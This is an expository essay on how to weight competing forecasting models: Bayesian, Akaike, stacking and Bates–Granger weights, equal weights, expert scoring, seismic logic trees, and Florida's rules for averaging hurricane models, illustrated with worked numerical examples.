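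Researchers have not settled on a method for weighting models. Katzenberger and colleagues report that independence still has no accepted definition and that most studies weight models equally. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes one scheme that weights models by past skill alone and another that also gives less weight to models with similar simulations of the past. A further scheme gives less weight to models with similar projections of the future, which risks penalising them for agreeing. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (2026) extends such weighting to scenarios of future emissions.

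### When agreement is evidence

Kuma and colleagues note that models can agree because they are all close to the truth or because they share code, and you can't tell which from their output alone. The reason affects how much weight their agreement deserves. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds on whether thefts will rise, and consults a model that gets such questions right 70% of the time. If it predicts a rise, the probability goes up to 70%. If a second model of the same quality also predicts a rise, the probability goes up to 84% if the two models are independent, but stays at 70% if the second is a copy of the first.

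Agreement between models is evidence for their conclusion only to the extent that they would have disagreed if it were false. To judge this, a forecaster can list each model's outside inputs, such as data, code, assumptions and expert opinions, then change one that the models share and see whether all the answers move together. Models A and B use the same theft records. If those records come from one quiet city, both models' estimates will be too low for a rougher city, and their agreement that the rate is below 10% is not evidence about the rate there. A forecaster can run the same check when three methods of forecasting AI timelines agree.

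Agreement between models is most informative when they differ on the assumption in doubt. If people doubt that the theft rate is constant, agreement between two constant-rate models doesn't resolve that doubt. But if models A and B led to nearly the same reserve, the insurer could stop arguing about the trend.

Correcting for dependence can go too far. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge that their formula might unfairly penalise independent models that resemble each other because they both approach the truth. Merrifield and colleagues describe a later fix, which measures performance and similarity on separate sets of variables. Code may also be popular because it is good, in which case its many descendants carry some information about quality. A forecaster who knows that several teams tested the alternatives and chose the same code has a reason to give the models built on it more weight than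 a single model.

### A share for "none of these"

Bayesian weights compare the candidates only with one another, which is how a wrong model reached 98.5% in Bignozzi and Tsanakas's simulation. Li and Dunson (2018), in *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities*, propose an absolute weight instead,

exp(−n × KL)

where n is the number of observations and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a model's distribution is from the true one. The truth is unknown, so they substitute a very flexible model fitted to the same data. Suppose n × KL is 0.5 for one model and 1.5 for another. Their absolute weights are 61% and 22%. If the values are 5 and 6 instead, the weights are 0.7% and 0.25%. The relative weights are 73% and 27% in both cases, and only the absolute ones reveal that the second pair fits badly.

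This is a useful warning, but it doesn't give the probability that all the candidates are wrong. The flexible model also learns from the same data as the candidates, so it is little help with extreme losses or a future unlike the past.

A forecaster can leave the "none of these" share at zero and state that the margin holds only if one of the candidates is roughly right. This is honest, but people who use the figure tend to forget the condition. The forecaster can instead set a share above zero, assume nothing about the outcomes in it, and report a range of failure rates. Suppose the share is 5% and the candidates together imply that a margin fails 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then between 0.95% and 5.95%, depending on whether the unknown outcomes all fall within the margin or all exceed it. If the share is larger than the permitted failure rate, no margin can be guaranteed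 to meet the target.

The forecaster can also fill the share with a deliberately wide distribution. This produces a single answer, but one that depends on choices nothing in the data supports. The bicycle insurer's $1.25 million reserve fails about one year in a hundred if model A is right. Giving a 5% share to a normal distribution with the same mean and three times the spread raises the failure rate to about 2%. Centring that distribution on $1.5 million instead raises it to about 5%.

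A long record of outcomes that fell outside every model's range could help set the size of the share, but it would not tell us what the next surprise will look like. Knutti and colleagues note that reweighting existing climate simulations cannot easily produce a result outside the models' range. They add that this range may be too narrow if every model lacks the same process, or too wide if some models are unrealistic, and that nobody knows which.

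## Weighting models by past performance

The obvious way to weight candidate models is by how well each has predicted so far. Statisticians have several formulas for this, which can give very different weights for the same record because they rest on different assumptions about the true model.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging is the procedure Bignozzi and Tsanakas describe, in which a forecaster updates prior probabilities for the models as data arrive. The updated weight of model i is

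P(Mᵢ | data) = P(Mᵢ) × P(data | Mᵢ) / Σ P(Mⱼ) × P(data | Mⱼ)

where P(data | Mᵢ), the marginal likelihood, is the probability the model gave to the data that actually arrived. These weights are probabilities of truth only in a closed set. In an open set they still converge on a single model, the one closest to the truth, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, point out.

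Bayesian updating quickly concentrates the weight on one model. A model's log score for an observation is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that outcome. If two models start with equal prior probabilities and one scores higher by an average of d per observation, the odds in its favour after n observations are exp(n × d). When d is 0.1, the better model typically assigned the outcomes about 10% more probability than its rival did, and the odds in its favour are 2.7 to 1 after 10 observations and 22,000 to 1 after 100.

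One model can take nearly all the weight even when both are wrong. Suppose annual losses average 100 with a standard deviation of 20. One model puts the average at 90, another puts it at 113.4, and both have the standard deviation right. The first model's expected lead is 0.1 per observation. If it keeps that average lead over 100 observations, it has 99.995% of the weight and the combined forecast is 90, although a roughly equal average of the two models would have been almost exactly correct.

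The lead is also noisy. Its standard deviation over 100 observations is about 0.12 in this example, so the worse model is ahead in about one record in five. In about one record in ten, the formula gives the worse model more than 100 times the weight of the better one.

When a model has unknown parameters, its marginal likelihood averages its fit over a prior for them. Li and Dunson object that the weights are very sensitive to this prior. Suppose the bicycle insurer's model B has an unknown yearly rise in the theft rate, and the records suggest a rise of about half a percentage point. A prior spread evenly from 0 to 1 point gives model B about ten times the marginal likelihood of a prior spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. Model B's forecast is nearly the same in both cases, but its odds relative to model A change about tenfold.

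Li and Dunson's own absolute weights, which they call D-probabilities, are less sensitive to the prior because they use models already fitted to the data. But the odds between models still become extreme as observations accumulate. In the annual-loss example, if the flexible reference model matched the truth, the two models would have absolute weights of 29% and 11% after 10 observations. After 100, the better model's weight would be only about four in a million, but still 22,000 times the other's.

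### Akaike weights

Akaike weights are meant to favour the models that will predict new data best, whether or not any of them is true. They start from Akaike's information criterion,

AIC = −2 log L + 2p

where L is the likelihood of the data under the model's best-fitting parameters and p is the number of parameters. The penalty of 2p is there because a model fits the data used to tune it better than it will fit new data. The weight of model i is

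exp(−AICᵢ / 2) / Σ exp(−AICⱼ / 2)

The formula assumes that new data will come from the same process as the old. It does not require any of the candidate models to be true, but its penalty is an approximation that is most accurate when the model's form is right. A common alternative, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), replaces 2p with p log n. BIC is based on an approximation to the marginal likelihood, so BIC weights approximate those of Bayesian model averaging and likewise assume that one of the candidates is true.

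The choice between these penalties can decide the result. *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging* (Jackson, Thompson and Sharples, 2009) compared two ways of repairing an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Endovascular repair, done from inside the artery, costs more than open surgery, and the paper examined whether its benefits justify the price. The models differed on three yes-or-no questions, giving eight combinations. One question was whether endovascular repair raises the later risk of death from cardiovascular disease. In a trial of about 1,000 patients, it roughly tripled that risk in the second year (95% interval 1.1 to 8.4 times). The model with this effect got 80% of the weight under AIC but 26% under BIC.

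| | AIC weights | BIC weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the model with all three effects | 31% | 0.4% |
| Weight on the model with none of them | 3% | 56% |
| Average extra cost per quality-adjusted year of life gained | £92,800 | £24,900 |
| Probability that endovascular repair is worthwhile at £20,000 per year gained | 7% | 35% |

In the original analysis, which included all three effects, that last probability was 1%. A health service willing to pay £40,000 for a quality-adjusted life year would reject endovascular repair based on the AIC average but accept it based on the BIC average, even though both averages use the same patients and the same eight models.

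Jackson and colleagues prefer AIC because deaths among such patients have many causes and no candidate model is likely to be exactly true. They cite simulations in which BIC predicted better when a few large effects generated the data, and AIC predicted better when many small effects also contributed. But using AIC is equivalent to using BIC with prior probabilities that favour larger models more as data accumulate. When a one-parameter model is compared with a two-parameter model on 1,000 observations, the larger model starts with a prior probability of 92%.

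They could not score every disagreement. The results also depended on whether 5% of patients die within 30 days of open surgery, as in the trial, or 8%, as in routine hospital records. Choosing between these rates depends on which data represent future patients, so they left that choice out of the averaging.

### Stacking

Bayesian and Akaike weights score each model separately. Stacking scores the combination instead. The forecaster first collects each model's forecasts of outcomes that it was not fitted to, for example by leaving out one observation at a time and refitting. The weights are then the non-negative numbers, adding up to one, that maximise

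(1/n) × Σₜ log( Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(yₜ) )

where fᵢ(yₜ) is the probability density that model i gave to outcome yₜ.

For the two models that put average losses at 90 and 113.4, the best weights are about 59% and 41%, and the combined average is 99.6. More data bring the estimated weights closer to these values instead of pushing them towards 0 and 1. Stacking therefore suits an open set. It assumes only that the models will predict future outcomes about as well as they predicted past ones. But it cannot correct an error that all the models share. If the two models had put average losses at 110 and 113.4, stacking would have put all the weight on the first, and the forecast would still have been too high.

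It also needs a reasonably long record. Wang and colleagues report simulations and empirical tests in which weights chosen by this kind of log score did poorly in small samples and well only in large ones.

Scoring the weighted average can also prevent near-copies of one model from reducing the weight of the others. Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson (2026), in *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles*, built a toy example with two climate models, each perfect in one hemisphere and equally wrong in the other, so the ideal weights were half each. They then added copies of the second model. With ten copies, the first model's weight fell to about one eleventh when they scored every model separately, but stayed at a half when they scored the weighted average. They argue that scoring the average makes a separate correction for dependence between models unnecessary.

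That holds for errors visible in the observations, but Grusdt and colleagues warn that the method tends to make the uncertainty look artificially small. It also requires a prior over sets of weights, and the choice of prior can strongly affect the result. With 38 climate models, a prior that treated every set of weights as equally likely kept the combined estimate of climate sensitivity close to the simple average, even though the evidence supported a lower value.

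### The Bates–Granger weight

The economists Bates and Granger proposed a weight in 1969 for forecasts that are single numbers instead of distributions. It minimises the variance of the combined error. If two forecasts have error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the weight on the first is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The formula assumes that both forecasts are unbiased and that the sizes and correlation of their errors will stay the same. It makes no assumption about a true model. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 and 15:

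| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the better model | Combined error with best weight | With equal weights | With a weight of 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 11.0 |

A weight of 1.24 on the better model leaves the worse one with −0.24. If the better model forecasts 100 and the worse one 130, the combined forecast is 93, lower than both. The models usually err in the same direction and the worse one errs further, so when the worse model's forecast is the higher of the two, the better model's is probably too high as well. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when the correlation between the models' errors exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, here 0.67.

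A forecaster cannot distinguish these three cases from a short record. If ten pairs of past errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The best weight could then be anything from 0.66 to 1.43, even if the forecaster knew both standard deviations exactly. The standard deviations are also uncertain. If two models were equally good and had independent errors, their estimated standard deviations would still differ by a ratio of 15 to 10 or more in about a quarter of ten-observation records.

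Bates and Granger suggested a simpler version that ignores the correlation and weights each model in proportion to one over its mean squared error. This gives the better model a weight of 0.69 in every row of the table. Ignoring the correlation reduces accuracy only slightly when the correlation is 0.5, but at 0.8 the combination is less accurate than the better model alone.

### The record of simple averages

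Estimated weights often do worse than equal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the best weights can never do worse than equal ones. Wang and colleagues trace the finding through decades of forecasting competitions and economic studies. In the M4 competition of 100,000 data series, an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple methods came sixth for point forecasts overall. In a study of forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, few weighting schemes beat the simple average.

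Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. They support this with simulations and a reanalysis of an earlier study of US economic forecasts. They also recommend ignoring correlations between forecast errors when estimating weights.

Claeskens and colleagues explain the effect with algebra. If the estimated weight w is independent of the forecasts y₁ and y₂, the variance of the combined forecast has an extra term,

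Var(w) × Var(y₁ − y₂)

which is zero when the weight is fixed at a half. The more the forecasts disagree, the more an error in the weight costs.

They checked this by simulating a series in which each value depends on the previous two. One forecast used only the latest value and the other only the value before it. They estimated the weights from 30 observations and repeated the exercise a million times. These are some of the resulting error variances, with the better forecast's own variance for comparison:

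| Larger error standard deviation ÷ smaller | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated weights, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 1.15 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1.28 | 1.69 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1.51 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

When the forecasts are equally good, the full formula makes the error variance about 4% larger than equal weights do. When one forecast's errors are 50% larger than the other's, the formula makes the variance about 16% smaller. Most of that gain comes from relying less on the bad forecast, and dropping it would have done almost as well. The version that ignores correlation is the safest of the four because it is close to the best figure in every row.

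Equal weights do better than weights based on past performance when the candidate models are about equally accurate, which is common because forecasters have usually discarded the bad models already. Their success in those cases doesn't show that they are best in general. The gain can also be tiny. Smith and Wallis judged it to have no practical significance in one well-known example.

Some researchers dispute this explanation. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 result that, in large samples, the variability comes entirely from estimating the models, not the weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle to the low power of the usual statistical tests to detect that a weighted combination is better, and finds that more efficient estimation avoids the problem. Both objections matter most when data are plentiful. With 30 observations or fewer, the loss of accuracy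 in the simulation above is hard to avoid.

### When wrong weights do more harm than equal ones

Seasonal weather forecasts are a good test of how much data the weights need, because meteorologists can rerun their models on past seasons. Weigel (2011), in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, describes a test with two European forecasting systems and about 40 years of summer temperatures. An equal-weight combination was clearly more accurate than either system alone. Weights estimated from all 40 years improved accuracy further, but weights estimated from fewer than 20 years made the combination less accurate than equal weighting did.

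Climate projections have no comparable record, because nobody has observed several separate centuries of warming to compare with the models. A model that does well today may also do badly in a warmer world, where processes that are now minor, such as the release of carbon from soils, could become important. In *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections*, Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) used a simple simulation of two models and found that wrong weights can lose more accuracy than the best weights gain. This risk is greatest where natural variability is large, because uneven weights cancel out less of the random weather in each model's run.

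With the Bates–Granger formula, ranking two models wrongly does more harm than ranking them correctly does good. If their errors are independent with standard deviations of 10 and 15, the formula's weights reduce the error variance from 81 under equal weights to 69. Swapping the weights raises it to 117, so the loss is three times the gain. This ratio holds for any two models with independent errors, because the variance is a quadratic function of the weight. A forecaster who knows the size of the gap between two models, but not which is better, should therefore choose the formula's weights over equal ones only if more than 75% sure of the ranking. At 75%, the best weights are halfway between the two.

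Climate scientists are seldom that sure, because a model that scores well on one quantity may not score well on another. Knutti and colleagues note that a model's error in present-day rainfall, for example, is easy to measure, but that there is no agreement on how to use that error to judge its projections. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected global temperature, it gave less weight to models that had warmed too fast over the historical period. *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* (2024) examines whether the same weights also improve projections of other quantities, such as rainfall, and concludes, "It depends."

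Grusdt and colleagues write that climate scientists now widely accept the need for weights that reflect performance and independence. Such weights are easier to defend for global temperature, where past and future warming are closely linked physically, than for regional rainfall. In 2011, Weigel advised keeping equal weights unless what scientists can observe is clearly related to what they want to predict. Newer methods calculate weights more carefully, but they don't supply the missing observations.

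### When performance weights are worth using

Performance weights are worth using when the models differ clearly in accuracy and there are enough past errors to measure the difference. For unbiased forecasts with normally distributed errors, estimating the Bates–Granger weights of k models from n past errors raises the error variance by a fraction of about

(k − 1) / (n − k)

above what the ideal weights would give. For two models and 30 past errors this is 3.6%, close to the cost in the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues. For ten models it is 45%, which few sets of weights can earn back.

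For two models, setting this cost equal to the gain from the ideal weights shows how long a record the forecaster needs. The figures below assume that the better model has an error standard deviation of 10 and that the errors have a correlation of 0.5:

| Worse model's error standard deviation | Past errors needed before estimated weights beat equal ones, on average |
|---|---|
| 15 | 7 |
| 12 | 25 |
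| 11 | 85 |
| 10.5 | about 320 |

Unequal weights are therefore worthwhile after a handful of forecasts if the models differ greatly in quality, even though such a short record leaves the exact weights very uncertain. They are not worthwhile if the difference is small. If it is moderate, the forecaster can ignore correlations, forbid negative weights and move the resulting weights part of the way back towards equality.

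The past errors also have to come from separate tests. If the models' ranking depends on the kind of year, a hundred daily forecasts from one calm year are closer to one test than to a hundred. Suppose a model leads its rival by 0.1 in average log score over those hundred forecasts, and its lead varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1. With no other information, the rival has about a one in four chance of leading next year, but the Bayesian formula gives odds of 22,000 to 1 against the rival.

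René and Longtin (2025), in *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty*, designed a method for cases where every candidate is somewhat wrong and conditions change between repeats of an experiment. They compare the errors a model makes with the errors it should make if it were right, and use the mismatch to estimate how much its performance could change. They reject a model only when another is better by more than this uncertainty in performance. This leaves a shorter, unweighted list of models, which more data from the same conditions does not necessarily reduce to one.

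Forecasters with a short record can sometimes also use records from similar problems. The second-most-accurate entry in the M4 forecasting competition used machine learning to weight nine standard methods, based on 42 features of each data series. Training on many thousands of series let it learn which methods suit which kinds of series. A bicycle insurer with five years of its own claims might do something similar with records from other cities, if thefts there follow similar patterns.

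Setting a margin requires evidence about the tail, which past performance rarely provides. A 50-year record has only a 22% chance of including a loss at the 1-in-200-year level, so a model's log score mostly reflects how well it predicts ordinary years. Wang and colleagues describe scoring rules that focus on the tail, and report that weights chosen with these rules gave better forecasts in volatile periods than weights based on the ordinary log score. Hurricane insurers have nothing like the thousands of daily returns to which financial firms can apply such rules.

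## Weighting models by judgement or equally

If the record is too short to score the models, people usually weight them equally or ask experts to set the weights. Equal weighting also involves judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate model.

### Equal weights

The usual defence of equal weights is the principle of indifference, which holds that possibilities should get equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Laplace relied on it two centuries ago, and the economist John Maynard Keynes named it. Using equal weights also prevents anyone from tilting them towards a preferred answer once the list of models is fixed, and simple averages have a good record for accuracy.

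The result of weighting equally depends on how the alternatives are listed. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, a paper on earthquake hazard by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, describes two boys with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If each boy is equally likely to toss, and picks one of his own coins at random, the chance of heads is 54%. If all five coins are equally likely, it is 58%. In the original example we know how the boy and the coin are picked, so 54% is correct. A forecaster without that knowledge could apply the principle of indifference to the boys or to the coins, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

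The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose an engineer knows only that the average interval between large earthquakes at a site is between 100 and 1,000 years. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance that the true average is under 200 years is 11%. But the same range can be written as a rate of 1 to 10 earthquakes per 1,000 years, and if every rate is equally likely, that chance is 56%.

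The most defensible way to divide the models is by the question in dispute. If the bicycle insurer's staff disagree about whether the theft rate is rising, "constant" and "rising" should each get half the weight. If they disagree about why bikes disappear, dividing the models by cause makes sense instead. A forecaster who can't choose between two divisions can calculate the answer under both.

Equal weights also don't show how much evidence supports them. Two models get 50% each whether they have performed equally well for thirty years or nobody has ever tested either.

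### Scoring the experts

Experts may know things that the record of forecasts doesn't show, such as that one hurricane model treats roofs crudely. But they can be overconfident or attached to their own work. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft, developed a method for testing them, usually called the classical model. Before judging the real question, the experts answer about ten questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

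If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. Call these shares pᵢ, and the shares that the expert actually gets sᵢ. With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

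In this invented example, three experts each answer ten questions, and their misses are split evenly between too high and too low. For simplicity, the example has no cut-off.

| Answers outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% |

Narrow ranges can't make up for the third expert's low calibration score, because calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and information scores usually by much less. If the three experts would give the bicycle insurer's model B weights of 20%, 50% and 80%, the simple average is 50%, but the average weighted by their scores is 25%.

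In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this method with equal weighting of experts in 33 professional studies. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them, but this was a weak test because it used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. When Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies on the product of calibration and information. A gap that large would arise by luck about one time in a thousand.

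The scored combinations did better because they were more informative, though. On the held-out questions, they were about twice as informative as the equal-weight ones, but their calibration was only about three quarters as good. That suits someone who wants a sharp forecast better than someone setting a margin, who mainly needs the upper percentile to be high enough. Robert Clemen had already questioned in 2008 whether the method's advantage held on questions not used to set the weights.

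The method also scores experts' estimates of quantities, not their opinions of models. An expert who knows last year's theft figures well may be a poor judge of whether a trend will continue. An analyst can avoid this problem by asking the experts directly for percentiles of next year's bill and using the models only as evidence.

### Logic trees

Earthquake hazard analysts have weighted models by judgement for decades because they have little choice. According to Zanetti's *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2023), historical catalogues often cover only a few centuries, but fully validating a hazard model would take thousands of years of data. The analysts' standard tool is the logic tree, which Kulkarni and colleagues proposed in 1984, according to *Logic trees*, part of the documentation for the hazard software OpenQuake.

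Each fork in the tree is a modelling choice, and each branch leaving it has a weight. The weights at a fork add up to one. A path from the trunk to a tip is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights of its branches.

Zanetti's simple example has two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Let the first be the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude m is

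10^(a − bm)

where a sets how active the region is and b sets how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get bigger. Let the second be a model of a particular fault that repeatedly produces large earthquakes of similar size. Suppose that the region has one earthquake a year of magnitude 4 or more, and that b could be 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1. The weights on b and the fault model's rate are invented.

| Path | Weight | Earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more per 1,000 years | Weight × rate |
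|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.1 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 1.0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Gutenberg–Richter, b = 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Fault model | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 |

The weighted average, which seismologists call the mean hazard, is 2.26 earthquakes per 1,000 years, or about one every 440 years. The three versions of the first model agree at magnitude 4 but differ by a factor of four at magnitude 7, so a good record of small earthquakes can't show which version is right. The fault model accounts for 71% of the mean. Raising its weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the mean by 13%.

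Large studies get such weights from panels. A 1997 report by the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee set out the procedure that most still follow. Proponents put forward models, a panel evaluates them, and a "technical integrator" turns the panel's judgements into weights and takes responsibility for the result. The panel members only have to agree that the final distribution represents the views of the group, or of the wider scientific community, even if they disagree about which model is right. The weights therefore describe informed opinion, so even a perfectly run panel will be wrong about a fault if the whole community is.

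Zanetti points out that panel members often give only verbal assessments, and the integrator has some freedom in turning these into numbers. Zanetti also doubts that scientists who can't give a precise probability for an earthquake can give a precise one for a model.

Italy's new national hazard model, MPS19, uses both testing and expert judgement to select and weight 11 models of how often earthquakes occur. It excludes models that failed a check against the earthquake catalogue or that independent experts found physically implausible. Each remaining model's weight is proportional to its test score multiplied by its score from an expert panel. Multiplying is reasonable if the two scores rest on separate evidence. But if the experts already know how the models perform on the catalogue, multiplying counts that evidence twice. For example, a model rated twice as high as its rival on both scores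 gets four times the weight.

The 11 models' estimates of the number of magnitude-4.5 earthquakes in Italy ranged from about 3 to 17 a year, with a weighted average of 5.7. The panel's two favourite models gave 4.75 and 6.1. Zanetti argues that a panel undecided between those two figures doesn't necessarily believe the values in between, such as 5.4. He would let experts say which ranges they hold with high, medium or low confidence, without giving those levels numbers. This avoids false precision, but an engineer who needs one figure still has to decide how much confidence is enough.

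### Whether the weights are probabilities

Multiplying weights along each path of a logic tree and adding up the results is valid if the weights are probabilities, which requires the branches to be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, question whether real trees meet these requirements, and few seismologists think any branch is exactly true.

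Scherbaum and Kuehn argued in 2011 that weights are not probabilities merely because they add up to one. Suppose an expert gives three models marks of 8, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the analyst divides by 20 to get weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. If the expert had treated the last two models as one and given it a 6, its weight would be 43%, not the 60% that the two had together. The combined probability of two models can't depend on whether they are listed separately or as one. Scherbaum and Kuehn therefore want analysts to elicit each weight as a probability from the start, expressing the degree of belief that the model "is the one that should be used".

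Musson gives a similar answer in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*. He writes that models are never true but some are better than others, so a model's weight is the probability that it is the best of those considered. Exactly one model must be the best, which satisfies the rules of probability.

This justifies the weights but does not fully justify the calculation. If the fault model is the best of the four paths, the true rate is probably nearer to 4 per 1,000 years than to 2, but it could be 3 or 10. The sum should use the expected rate given that the fault model is best, but analysts use the model's own output instead. This does little harm when the best model is close to the truth, but a lot when every model on the list is poor.

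Marzocchi and colleagues give up the probability interpretation and treat the tree as a way to produce a sample of reasonable models. They fit a smooth distribution to the sample to show where the true hazard is likely to be. Their method requires the models to be an unbiased sample of scientists' uncertainty, which is hard to ensure when someone has chosen them from the literature.

### The mean or a percentile

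The meaning of the weights affects which figure an engineer should take from the tree. In a 2005 debate in *Earthquake Spectra*, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured a percentile of the branches' results, such as the 85th. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean, as did Musson (2005) in *Against fractiles*. In the example above, the mean is 2.26 earthquakes per 1,000 years, the median is 2 and the 85th percentile is 4.

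The case for the mean is that decision makers need the overall chance of an earthquake next year, which the mean gives if the weights are probabilities. Multiplying that chance by the damage gives the expected loss. A percentile gives neither figure, and it can also leave out a serious possibility completely. If a branch with a weight of 5% has a rate 100 times that of all the others, the 90th percentile is still the others' rate, while the mean is about six times as high.

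Percentiles also depend on how the analyst separates chance from ignorance. If we treat Tom's choice of coin as chance, the tree has one branch for each boy, and the 90th percentile of the probability of heads is 73%. If we treat it as something we don't know, the tree has five branches and the 90th percentile is 80%. The mean is 54% either way. Real hazard models have the same problem. Replacing randomly scattered earthquakes with a detailed map of uncertain faults can greatly widen the gap between percentiles while barely changing the mean.

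One argument for percentiles is that the true model doesn't change from year to year. Marzocchi and colleagues compare a hazard tree to one unknown boy repeatedly tossing one unknown coin. The long-run frequency of heads is then 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never the weighted mean of 54%. They add that testing only the mean against observations can lead scientists to reject a reliable hazard model. Supporters of percentiles also dislike the mean's sensitivity to small weights on extreme branches, because experts find those weights hardest to judge. The 5% branch above would multiply the hazard by six, though its weight could as easily have been 1%.

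In the coin example, 54% is the right probability for a single toss whether or not the coin changes between tosses. But the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 460 if someone picks a new boy and coin for each toss, and 1 in 37 if they keep the same unknown coin throughout. An owner comparing next year's expected losses can therefore use the mean. An insurer that has to survive a run of bad years, or bad results on many policies at once, needs the whole spread of branches, because an error in the model affects every year and every policy.

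The 85th percentile is the figure at or below which 85% of the judged weight lies. The true hazard exceeds it 15% of the time only if the weights are right. Most analysts report the mean, which a 2021 textbook quoted by Zanetti calls "the nearly universal choice". Reporting the percentiles as well takes no extra work and lets readers see how far the branches disagree.

### Florida's averaging rule

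Florida law treats equal and judged weights differently. Under Florida Statutes' *Rate standards* (2025), a residential property insurer may base its rates on a straight or weighted average of two or more approved hurricane models. It must use the same average throughout the state, so it can't choose whichever mix gives the highest figure in each county. Only an insurer that uses a weighted average must also give the state regulator an actuarial justification showing that the resulting rate is "reasonable, adequate, and fair".

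Under Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* (2025), a 12-member commission, mostly officials, actuaries and academics, decides which models are acceptable. Insurers may not adjust an approved model. For flood insurance on homes, the law mentions only straight averages.

The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2023) describes a bill to introduce the averaging rule, and its analysis of the same title (2024) describes a bill to repeal it. The rule remains in the 2025 statutes.

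The law thus makes equal weights the default and requires a special justification only for unequal ones. But an insurer still chooses which models to average, and with six approved models it can form 57 different straight averages. The regulator can question that choice under its general power to review the judgement in a filing.

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, the state's own reinsurance fund, weights its models by rank when it estimates total losses. It ranks six models by the annual losses they predict for it, then gives them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% from lowest to highest. With five models, it used 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The Texas formula also assigns weights by rank.

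Under such a rule nobody has to judge the models, and no single extreme estimate can dominate. But a model can lose most of its weight because a competitor's estimate changed. The rule also assumes that middling estimates are more credible, which isn't true if most of the models share an error. The fund publishes a loss curve with equal weights for comparison. It can't publish the individual models' results, which the modelling firms treat as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the loss curve that other weights would have produced.

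### What to record

Nobody can prove a judged weight correct, but other people can check how it came about if the forecaster writes down enough. Here is what the bicycle insurer might record for model B, the one with a rising theft rate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weight | 30% |
| Range the group would accept | 10% to 50% |
| Reserve needed across that range | $1.48 million to $1.59 million |
| Reasons for | Claims files show more cut locks; thefts rose first in cities where cordless grinders appeared first |
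| Reasons against | The trend rests on a few years of data |
| Who set it | The claims manager and an outside actuary; the colleague who built model B gave evidence but had no vote |
| Results seen first | No; the group agreed on 30% before calculating the reserve, and did not change it afterwards |

The range shows whether the weight is worth arguing about. Here, a fivefold difference in the weight changes the reserve by only about 7%, so the group can stop debating it. The names matter because the people who know a model best are often those who built it. The US seismic procedure lets scientists act both as proponents of their own models and as evaluators of other people's, which works as long as readers can see who did what.

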